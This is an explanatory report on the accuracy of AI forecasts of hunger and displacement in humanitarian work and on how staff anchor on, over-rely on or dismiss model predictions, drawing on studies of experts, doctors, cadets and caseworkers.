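Where surveys have stopped, staff do not know the base rate, so they cannot tell how much to trust an alarm. The model may also be less sensitive there than where its developers tested it. If missing inputs reduced its sensitivity to 50% in the first country, it would miss five of the ten crises, and only 36% of its alarms would be right.

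### Why a 70% risk can mean different things in different countries

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 70% of the districts it gives a 70% chance of crisis should have one. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If one in ten of a country's districts has a crisis, a model that gives every district a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

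A model can be calibrated in one country and wrong in another simply because crises are more common in one of them. To correct for this, an analyst can use odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If the warning signs look the same in both countries, then

odds in the new country = stated odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

If a model is calibrated where 30% of districts have crises, its prediction of a 70% chance corresponds to about 38% in a country where 10% do. The 70% prediction is equivalent to odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. The base-rate odds are 0.43 in the original country and 0.11 in the new one, so the corrected odds are 2.33 × 0.11 ÷ 0.43, or about 0.6, which gives the 38%. In a country where half of all districts have crises, the same prediction would correspond to about 84%.

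This correction fails if the warning signs themselves differ. Button gives the example of a model trained in the Horn of Africa, where many people live off livestock and drought has been the main shock. The model is then applied in Latin America, where families may depend on coffee farming or mining.

A model can perform very badly when it is transferred to a new setting. Ndung'u and colleagues tested a model of living standards trained on surveys of about 1.2 million households in 36 African countries. When they applied it unchanged to areas with displaced people in South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia, almost all its estimates were close to the average of the training data. Its R², the share of the variation in survey results that a model accounts for, was near zero or negative. This means its estimates were about as accurate as giving every place the same average value, and sometimes less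 accurate.

After the researchers retrained the model on surveys of displaced people and their neighbours, R² rose to 0.62 in South Sudan, 0.44 in Zambia and 0.28 in Cameroon. They attribute the better result in South Sudan partly to its larger survey sample. Improving a model that transfers badly therefore requires more data from the ground, which is already lacking.

The same shortage limits checks on calibration. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) presents an automated system that gives 90-day probabilities of food crisis, emergency and famine for 43 countries. The C in its name stands for "calibrated", which Pedersen describes as a design goal that has not yet been demonstrated. Pedersen plans to publish a comparison of every forecast with the IPC result 90 days later, which is more than most developers offer. The comparison will not be possible where no IPC assessment takes place.

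### The accuracy of hunger forecasts

Machefer and colleagues trained models to forecast, up to nine months ahead, whether a district would be in IPC phase 3 (crisis) or worse. They used two sets of grades, one from the IPC and its West African counterpart and one from FEWS NET. Their main measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lenient. A model that ranked districts at random would score about the base rate.

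Across all countries, the score was about 0.88 for both sets of grades. For Nigeria it was only 0.429 with the IPC grades, despite more than 11,000 test records. Results were also weak in Burundi and Mali, where fewer than 5% of records showed a crisis. They were nearly perfect in Yemen and South Sudan, where crises were common.

Afghanistan scored 0.963 with the IPC grades, 90.7% of which showed a crisis, and 0.404 with the FEWS NET grades, 29.3% of which did. Random ranking would have scored about 0.91 and 0.29, so most of the difference reflects how common crises were in the records. The IPC records for Afghanistan start in 2017, when crises were already frequent, while the FEWS NET records start in 2011. An official who took 0.963 to mean that the model predicts crises in Afghanistan well would be mistaking the frequency of crises for the model's skill.

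The models also did better than assuming that the last known grade would continue, especially in districts whose grades changed over time. But they did poorly at predicting phase 4 (emergency) or worse and at predicting deterioration into or within a crisis, the two outcomes that would matter most for an early response. In half of the test periods, fewer than 5% of records showed these outcomes, so the models had few examples to learn from.

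When the researchers withheld a district's previous grade from the models that accept blanks, performance fell by at most seven percentage points. They conclude that such models could help where earlier assessments are unavailable. However, they needed an expert grade to compare with each forecast, so the accuracy figures exclude districts that were too dangerous to assess.

Human forecasts also vary in quality. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) compared FEWS NET's projections, which rely on expert analysis, with later assessments. The projections were right 78% of the time, but accuracy varied widely between regions and periods. The scores above are based on a different measure, so comparing them with this percentage does not show whether experts or models forecast better.

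Forecasts of acute malnutrition in children have been less successful. *High-frequency monitoring enables machine learning–based forecasting of acute child malnutrition* (Constenla-Villoslada, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier models based on satellite and other large datasets predicted it poorly. The paper proposes updating the model with frequent new measurements of malnutrition itself. That would be difficult in places such as Sudan, where agencies have had to drop many malnutrition surveys.

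### The accuracy of displacement forecasts

UNHCR tested its model on 2024 and 2025, using the same kind of score as Machefer and colleagues. The score was above 0.99 at every forecast length for the smallest class, which includes cells that nobody left, but much lower for movements of more than 500 people. The table compares UNHCR's best model for these large movements with a simple forecast that repeats the last known value.

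| Months ahead | Last known value repeated | UNHCR's best model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

A score of 0.49 is good for such rare events, but someone who saw only the 0.99 would expect far too much. The model did well in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan, where it had more past examples to learn from. It did worse around Lake Chad and in parts of West Africa, where large movements were more isolated and past examples were fewer. UNHCR counts people from its own registration records, so anyone who fled without registering is missing from both the forecasts and the test.

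Foresight has a longer public record. The Danish Refugee Council's dataset page *Future Displacement Forecasts* (2023, updated 2024) gives an average error of 19% over 188 forecasts. Half were within 10%, so a minority of large misses must have raised the average. About 60% of the forecasts were too low. In an early test on two countries, the error three years ahead was 7.6% for Afghanistan and 20% for Myanmar. Nair and colleagues attribute Myanmar's higher error partly to its poorer data. The model would have missed the flight of nearly a million Rohingya from Myanmar in 2017.

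These percentages are relative to the total number of displaced people, so they can hide a large error in the predicted change. Suppose a country has 1 million displaced people, Foresight forecasts 1.05 million for next year, and the true figure turns out to be 1.15 million. The error is less than 9%, but the model forecast only 50,000 of the 150,000 additional people who need shelter.

The forecast for 2025 is hard to judge. Arab News' *Why aid agencies are forecasting a sharp rise in forced displacement* reported that Foresight predicted 4.2 million displacements that year, but Egeland's *117.8 million people displaced* (2026) reports that the number of displaced people worldwide fell from 123.2 million to 117.8 million. These figures are not directly comparable because Foresight covers fewer than 30 countries. IDMC's *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2026) attributes the fall in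 displacement within countries largely to returns in Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Syria. It was the first such fall in a decade, so a model based on past patterns would have been unlikely to predict it.

### What experts advised in 2026

In a 2026 commentary in *Nature Food*, Weston Anderson of the University of Maryland and colleagues warned aid organisations against relying on AI alone to forecast hunger. The University of Maryland's *AI Can Help Predict Food Crises, but Experts Advise Caution* reports their concerns that models may do badly where data are poor, miss new kinds of threat and fail to recognise manipulated information, and that budget cuts push organisations to automate. WorldPop's *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security* adds that parties to a conflict sometimes deliberately alter data, so a human analyst needs to check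 the data. The commentary recommends that independent auditors accredit models and that an analyst review every forecast before it goes out.

FEWS NET's staff make similar arguments in Button's article. One asks how a global model could have allowed for the war in Ukraine, when major producers of wheat and fertiliser stopped exporting and prices soared. Another warns that a system built around one source, such as government price data, will fail if that source disappears. FEWS NET has an interest in this debate, since cheaper automated forecasts could replace some of its work. Anderson also speaks in support of the network in the article. But the test results support the concerns about sparse data and unprecedented events.

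The case for having staff review predictions is weaker than the case for reading them with caution. Nair and colleagues write that the humanitarian community largely missed the warning signs in Syria and Myanmar. They also compared Foresight's forecasts with experts' displacement projections in Humanitarian Response Plans. Foresight was more accurate in 9 of the 13 countries for which the plans gave numbers.

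## Anchoring on a first figure, and how far experience protects

Anchoring is the pull of a first figure on later estimates, and it occurs even when the figure is arbitrary. Analysts who review a model's forecast usually see it before making their own estimate. If the model predicts that 30,000 people in a district will need food, an analyst who would otherwise have guessed 15,000 may settle on 25,000.

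Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, describes the classic demonstration of anchoring. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the share of African countries belonging to the United Nations was above or below that number, then asked them to estimate the share. People who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and those who had seen 65 estimated 45%.

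One explanation for anchoring is that people start from the first figure, adjust it and stop too soon. Another, which Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2022) adopt in *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making*, is that people put so much effort into judging whether the figure could be right that they consider only answers close to it. More time should help if people are stopping too soon, but it might not if they are considering only nearby answers. Starting from a known figure is often sensible, though, as when an analyst bases this month's estimate of the number of hungry people on last month's and allows for what has changed.

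### Two measures of the pull

The anchoring index compares two groups of people who saw different anchors:

anchoring index = (mean estimate after high anchor − mean estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors.

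When the same person makes an estimate before and after seeing a model's, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

If the analyst wrote down 15,000, saw the model's 30,000 and changed the estimate to 25,000, the weight is 10,000 ÷ 15,000, or 0.67. A negative weight means the analyst moved away from the model's figure. If the two figures matched from the start, the weight is undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

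In a simple case, the two measures are equal. Someone who gives advice a weight of w reaches a final estimate of (1 − w) × first estimate + w × advice. If two groups of such people start from the same average but see different figures as advice, their final averages differ by w times the gap between those figures, so the anchoring index equals w.

Neither measure shows whether the pull was a mistake. A number from a wheel deserves no weight, but a good model deserves a lot. If the analyst's errors and the model's are independent, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight for the model is

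h² ÷ (h² + m²)

where h is the typical size of the human's errors and m that of the model's. The weight is 0.5 if they are equally accurate, and 0.8 if the analyst is typically off by 10,000 people and the model by 5,000. The formula no longer holds when both rely on the same incomplete survey, because they then share its errors.

### How crisis experts and laypeople responded to anchors

Between March and June 2021, Paulus and colleagues gave the same online tasks to 460 members of the public, 50 government and non-profit workers, and 21 humanitarian crisis experts. They recruited the first two groups through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and the experts through social media. The experts had almost 11 years' experience on average and are the only group that clearly resembles the staff who read humanitarian forecasts. The three groups total 531 people, although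 the summary of Paulus's dissertation gives 471. None of the tasks showed participants a model's prediction.

In the anchoring task, participants read that the UN had given COVID-19 emergency funds to 49 countries. Some also read that the highest amount was USD 58 million, and the others read that the lowest was USD 60,000. All of them then estimated the average amount per country. The indices in the table are calculated from the published means.

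| | Laypeople | Government and non-profit workers | Crisis experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates analysed | 309 | 39 | 19 |
| Mean after high anchor (USD) | 87.66 million | 86.1 million | 17.96 million |
| Mean after low anchor (USD) | 30.32 million | 11.42 million | 11.42 million |
| Anchoring index | 0.99 | 1.29 | 0.11 |

Paulus and colleagues found significant anchoring in all three groups, even though the index suggests that experience protected the experts almost completely. The strength of the anchoring did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .74, meaning that chance alone would often produce differences this large).

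Outliers explain much of the contradiction. An average cannot exceed the highest amount, yet two groups' mean estimates were far above USD 58 million. The answer box accepted any number up to 999,999,999, so a few people who typed an extra zero could have distorted the means. If 20 of the 39 government and non-profit workers saw the high anchor and one of them entered USD 900 million, the other 19 would have averaged about USD 43 million. Without that answer, the group's index would fall from 1.29 to 0.55. The researchers compared the groups with a method that limits the influence of such answers.

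Their published statistics also allow a comparison based only on the order of the answers, not their size. Without anchoring, a randomly chosen person who saw the high anchor would have a 50% chance of giving a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who saw the low anchor. If about half of each group saw each anchor, the statistics imply that this chance was about 82% among laypeople, 91% among government and non-profit workers and 84% among experts, so by this measure the experts were no better protected than laypeople.

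The experts' index of 0.11 is doubtful for another reason. Their mean after the low anchor is the same as the government and non-profit workers' mean, in both the journal article and the dissertation. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. If that mean is wrong for the experts, their index could be as high as 0.31, since nobody could enter a negative amount. There were also only 19 experts, so a few different answers would change the index considerably.

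Another weakness of the task is that both anchors were real information. Someone who knows that the largest grant was USD 58 million can rule out a higher average, while someone who knows only the smallest grant has no upper limit. Two sensible people could therefore give very different estimates without either being biased. The experts' mean after the high anchor was at least possible, so they may have made better use of what they knew.

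### Three other biases in the same experiments

Paulus and colleagues conclude that the experts were the least biased group overall, but their results for the other three biases do not support this well.

The framing effect is the influence of wording on a choice. Participants chose between two programmes for a country where 60,000 people were expected to die of COVID-19. In one version, the first programme would save 20,000 people for certain and the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other version described the same options in terms of deaths, so 40,000 people would certainly die under the first programme. Under the deaths wording, the share who chose the first programme fell from 84% to 64% among laypeople, from 78% to 48% among government and non-profit workers, and from 75% to 22% among experts.

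The wording therefore shifted the experts' choices the most, although 21 people are too few to rule out chance. The researchers nevertheless describe the experts as the least affected. They base this on a regression that tested whether the groups differed in how often they chose each option, not whether the wording affected some groups more than others.

To measure confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour information that supports an existing view, the researchers asked participants whether they would help a company test an AI system for predicting infections. Participants then chose which of ten articles to read, five in favour of such systems and five against. Laypeople chose an average of 1.75 articles that supported their decision and 1.38 that opposed it. Experts chose more opposing articles (1.67, compared with 1.38 supporting ones), but neither their preference nor the difference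 between the groups was significant. Experienced analysts did show confirmation bias in a later workshop.

The fourth bias, the bias blind spot, is the tendency to see less bias in oneself than in others. Participants read descriptions of eight biases and rated how much each affected their own decisions and other people's. Experts considered others significantly more prone to automation bias than themselves (p = .005). The difference for anchoring was not significant (p = .121).

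The figures in Paulus and colleagues' paper suggest that the blind spot was strongest among experts, although the paper reports that it was weakest. According to the published table, they subtracted each person's rating of others from their rating of themselves, so a lower score means a larger blind spot. The experts had the lowest scores of the three groups. Some of them may have been less biased than the people they had in mind. But an expert who thinks automation bias mainly affects colleagues has little reason to check for it in their own judgments.

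### When the first figure comes from a model

Experiments in which an AI supplies the anchor have involved other professions and laypeople. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts saw the same images again with an AI's estimates. In each round, they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

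The AI's estimates were very accurate for only about half of the images, but they reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. In the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier figure a weight of 0.55. Time pressure raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48, which is a concern for aid workers, who often have to decide quickly. For comparison, Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3, and a study of AI-assisted cancer risk assessment in which family doctors gave it 0.54.

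Experience reduced anchoring on the first figure but did not eliminate it. On a related measure of reliance on the AI, which runs from 0 to 1, experts with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five. Only two of the 28 experts had under five years' experience, so the exact difference is uncertain.

A model can reduce the average error and still cause mistakes at a threshold. One genetic test, for example, requires at least 25% tumour cells. In 560 judgements, experts moved from the correct side of this threshold to the wrong side 38 times after seeing the AI's estimate, and from the wrong side to the correct side 29 times. The same could happen where aid depends on a cut-off, such as the line between IPC phases 2 and 3.

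Some of the AI's apparent influence may come from the experts' second look at the images. An expert who looked more carefully the second time would have moved closer to the truth, and therefore often closer to the AI, without relying on it. No comparison group repeated the task without the AI. However, experts also moved toward the AI when doing so made their estimates worse, although less strongly, so a second look is unlikely to explain all of the AI's apparent influence.

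Collins questions whether following a model's advice should count as anchoring bias. In a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers the AI was 85% accurate and showed them training examples that matched this figure. In the test, the AI was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed some of its answers. Workers with 25 seconds per case rejected these reversed answers more often than those with 10 seconds.

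Collins argues that the workers had good reason to trust the AI, given what the researchers had told and shown them. In a second experiment, workers with an AI did worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, but much better when it was right. If Collins is right, the fault lay in the information the workers were given about the AI's accuracy. An aid official who accepts the hunger model's misleadingly high score for Afghanistan could be in the same position.

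A user's first experience of a model can become an anchor. De Brito Duarte and Campos, in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, cite a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues on this effect. Users who see a system do well at first may overrate it and keep relying on it too heavily, and a bad start may have the opposite effect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also cites evidence that good first impressions increase over-reliance. An office whose flood model gets its first three warnings right might therefore be slow to notice if the model later becomes less accurate.

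Such impressions can change. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which people adjusted how much they relied on an AI to match its accuracy, even though nobody had told them how accurate it was. Humanitarian staff have less opportunity to do this, because they often cannot find out whether a forecast was right.

### Seeing the prediction before or after judging

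One precaution is to make an estimate before looking at the model's. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) offers some support for this from an experiment without AI advice. People who saw an anchor before reading background information stayed closer to it than people who saw it afterwards. The average distance between estimate and anchor was about half the distance between the true value and the anchor in the first group, and about two-thirds in the second. But the reported effect size is 0.52 standard deviations, while the published averages imply about 0.8, so the result needs confirmation.

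*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with an assistant based on the language model GPT-4. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85% overall, and those who first answered alone scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. The AI-first group did do significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. With conventional resources only, doctors scored 75%. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so being drawn towards its answers was probably an advantage.

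The trial also found that doctors' answers could anchor the assistant. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the assistant along with the case, and its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the assistant's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it was not given them. An aid worker who tells a chatbot "I think 20,000 people need food" before asking for its estimate may get much the same number back. A forecasting model that uses only rainfall, prices and conflict data does not have this problem.

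Kokje and colleagues tested delayed advice in three experiments with laypeople in Germany, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In the last experiment, 86 participants first answered on their own and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. Their final answers were right 93.2% of the time, not significantly different from when the AI's answer appeared with the photographs.

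Participants kept a correct first answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, and they still kept a wrong first answer 41% of the time when the AI rightly contradicted it. A person's first estimate can thus become an anchor that competes with the AI's, a risk that de Brito Duarte and Campos also describe.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice reduces over-reliance but makes people reject more correct advice. That describes the cases in which participants saw the AI's answer, but in the last experiment they saw it only if their own answer differed. Across all cases, people who judged first did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the participant had made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted them to reconsider. Shared mistakes are likely in aid work too, because analysts and models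 often depend on the same surveys.

An experiment by Agudo and colleagues with 150 people had the opposite result, according to the research summary *Judge first, then ask*. People who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the simulated AI was wrong, while people who saw its advice first did better when it was right. Unlike Agudo's participants, those in Germany never saw the AI's answer if it matched their own, so judging first also meant getting less information.

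The same summary describes a 2026 reanalysis of more than 41,000 decisions in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. The reanalysis tested a procedure in which a person and a model judge each case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the model's advice and letting them accept or reject it. The least accurate people gained about 8 points and the most accurate less than 2, so the procedure may offer little to an office with very good analysts. It also caught fewer of the model's mistakes than showing people the advice did. Between a fifth and nearly half of cases needed a second person, and a small field office may not have anyone to spare.

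Researchers are still working on the question. Suffel (2026), in *Anchor-In-The-Loop*, outlines a laboratory experiment that varies the order and the warnings people receive about accuracy. Its aviation-inspired forecasting task is closer to humanitarian forecasting than face matching is. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding an AI's answer until an accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or strengthen a wrong first guess.

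Whether aid staff should make their own estimate before or after seeing the forecast probably depends on the model. Analysts who commit to their own estimate first may give too little weight to a hunger model that has performed well, but their estimate may be the safer starting point where the model has performed badly, as in Nigeria. Analysts usually have a figure in mind already, though. They know the last IPC phase and last year's number of people in need, and the form they fill in may contain a pre-filled answer, which is an anchor that someone chose deliberately. If they record an estimate before opening the forecast, they may therefore anchor on an older figure instead of the model's. The office would still have a record of both estimates, so if a later survey reaches the district, staff can check which was closer and how much weight they should have given the model.

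## When staff follow or dismiss a model's recommendation

An analyst who disagrees with a model's estimate of hunger can settle on a figure between the model's and their own. Staff who receive a flag or a priority score often have to either follow it or dismiss it, because they are making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to send an assessment team to a district or give a family food. Researchers have studied this choice mainly with doctors, military cadets, public officials and laypeople.

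### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the system did not flag

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow an automated system's wrong advice, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the system failed to detect it. *The humanitarian AI paradox* (van der Boor and van der Boor, 2026), a paper on mental health care in emergencies, gives a hypothetical example of a commission error. An AI tool misreads a local expression of grief as a symptom of psychosis, a clinician accepts the label, and the patient receives unnecessary medication or goes to hospital. The paper also cites a survey in which 70% of aid workers reported using AI every week, mostly commercial chatbots rather than forecasting models.

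As an example of an omission error, suppose a flood map shows no flag for a district because its rain gauge has stopped reporting. A local partner has phoned twice about rising water, but an officer who would normally follow up such calls sees no flag there and turns to the flagged districts instead. This is automation bias only if the officer would have acted without the map. If nobody had phoned, the district might have gone unnoticed even without the map.

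Omission errors are hard to measure because researchers need to know what people would have noticed without the system. Most recent experiments give participants advice and record whether they take it, so they reveal more about commission errors. Omission errors may also attract less criticism. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that psychologists have consistently found that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for equally harmful action. A manager may have to explain why a convoy went to the wrong district, but may not have to explain why nothing went to a district the model didn't flag.

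### Rejecting good advice, or following it only when it fits

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a model's advice even though it is more accurate than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give a military example from 1988, when the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

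*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which laypeople gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Experienced food security analysts are more like these professionals than like the laypeople.

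Doctors can also leave good advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected the model's correct answers, but others may have asked it poor questions, so the gap between the model alone and the doctors who used it can't be attributed to aversion alone.

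Selective adherence means following advice only when it fits one's expectations. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc proposed the idea and tested it in experiments, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) summarises. Participants showed no general tendency to follow the algorithm, but they were more likely to accept a negative assessment of someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

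An overall rate of agreement can hide differences in how staff treat different groups. Suppose an aid worker reviews 20 low-need scores, ten for displaced families and ten for local ones, and accepts nine of the scores for displaced families but only five of those for local families. The worker has followed the model 70% of the time overall, but has rejected five low scores for local families and only one for displaced families.

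Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also ran their own online experiment, in which 260 people chose job candidates with the help of an algorithm's scores. Some participants saw scores that discriminated against certain applicants, and about 60% of these participants did not report noticing the bias when asked. They still changed more scores than people who saw unbiased ones, so some probably corrected individual scores that looked wrong without recognising the pattern. Participants with more negative attitudes towards the applicants' group were more likely to miss the bias. In a displacement crisis, the staff least likely to notice that a model undercounts displaced families' needs may be those who already think these families exaggerate.

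### What happens when the advice is wrong

One of the most direct tests took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from the language model ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered suggestions, while the other half received suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

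Doctors who received unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These figures are averages over all six cases, three of which contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three, the unadjusted loss in them was about 23 points, twice the unadjusted average loss. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used the model, although they didn't have to.

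The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it probably overstates the harm of following wrong advice. A doctor who gets a wrong suggestion loses the help that a right one would have given, and may also abandon a correct diagnosis. Only abandoning the diagnosis is automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below baseline, which suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. Right advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable. This presumably refers to odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. A tenfold increase in odds would raise a 50% chance of being right to 91%.

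Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists classified correctly.

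| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. An office that tests its staff only on cases the model gets right would therefore see little difference between experienced and inexperienced staff. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms.

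Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors had a chatbot's help and others did not. Researchers tested whether a computer could tell the two groups' clinical notes apart, and it performed close to chance. They concluded that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed, and the test did not separate out cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

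Kahn and colleagues studied both over-reliance and aversion. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer.

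In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Judging by the number of trials, these percentages probably include cases in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people gave in to wrong advice. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, compared with 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. For the public, the two figures were almost the same.

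Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the cadets' better results. Skill at the task may also explain them. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, about what guessing would achieve. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when more people had used AI.

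### What makes each error more likely

Heavy workloads, time pressure and inexperience all increase automation bias, according to a 2012 review of clinical studies that van der Boor and van der Boor cite. They point out that these conditions are typical of humanitarian work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) adds complex tasks to the list. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people also defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. Deference might therefore be greatest in districts that no survey team can reach, where the model's data are probably worst.

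The strength of these effects is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Much of the classic research was also on older automated systems in aviation and monitoring, not AI.

A model's good record can make staff less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Checking less may sometimes be a sensible use of time. If it takes two hours to check a district's forecast by phone, staff spend ten hours for each mistake they find when one forecast in five is wrong, and 100 hours when one in 50 is wrong. Staff who stop checking the more accurate model will miss its few mistakes but may use the time for something more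 valuable. As with good first impressions, they may not notice if the model later gets worse.

Conversely, people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, according to earlier research that Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite. This is reasonable if the mistake is new evidence about the model's accuracy, but a single mistake is weak evidence. If a model makes one forecast a month, and each independently has an 80% chance of being right, the chance of at least one mistake in the first three months is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Two offices using the same model could therefore form opposite opinions of it by luck.

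Experience tends to make people less willing to follow a model. This reluctance helped the radiologists when the advice was wrong, but it hurt the professional forecasters when the advice was right. Having senior staff review a model's output should therefore help most where the model is inaccurate.

Long use of a system may also weaken the skills people need to question it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites a study of doctors who had used AI extensively to detect abnormal growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate fell from 28% to 22%. Whether this happens to aid workers is unknown, but they can lose a system suddenly, as they did when FEWS NET went offline in January 2025.

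### How public officials used predictions

Public officials are a closer comparison for aid staff than radiologists, because they decide who gets help and have to answer to supervisors. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses a field experiment with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 newly registered job seekers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, using data from October 2013 to February 2014. A model predicted how long each job seeker would be unemployed. Caseworkers recorded their own estimate first, then saw the model's prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases. The employment service wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long unemployment and give those people more support.

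The caseworkers learned from the predictions but did not act as the service had intended. They put more effort into people predicted to have short spells of unemployment, and were more likely to schedule a second meeting with them within a month. These people then left unemployment faster. The caseworkers might have done very well on a test of whether they understood the predictions, even though their help went to people who needed it less.

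Arni and Körtner attribute this to fear of blame. Supervisors monitored how quickly people found work. Without a prediction, a caseworker could attribute a long spell of unemployment to a difficult case, but once the model had predicted a short spell, the same result looked like the caseworker's fault. The effect was strongest when the caseworker also expected a short spell. Caseworkers who saw no prediction did not favour the people they considered easy cases, which counts against the idea that caseworkers just preferred easy successes. But the experiment varied only whether caseworkers saw the predictions, not how closely supervisors monitored their work, so it did not test the blame explanation directly.

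Social accountability may make people check a model's advice more carefully and still lead them to check the wrong cases, which complicates the claim in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that accountability reduces automation bias. For example, a field coordinator who fears an embarrassing surprise might focus on a district with a low predicted risk and neglect one where everyone already expects the worst.

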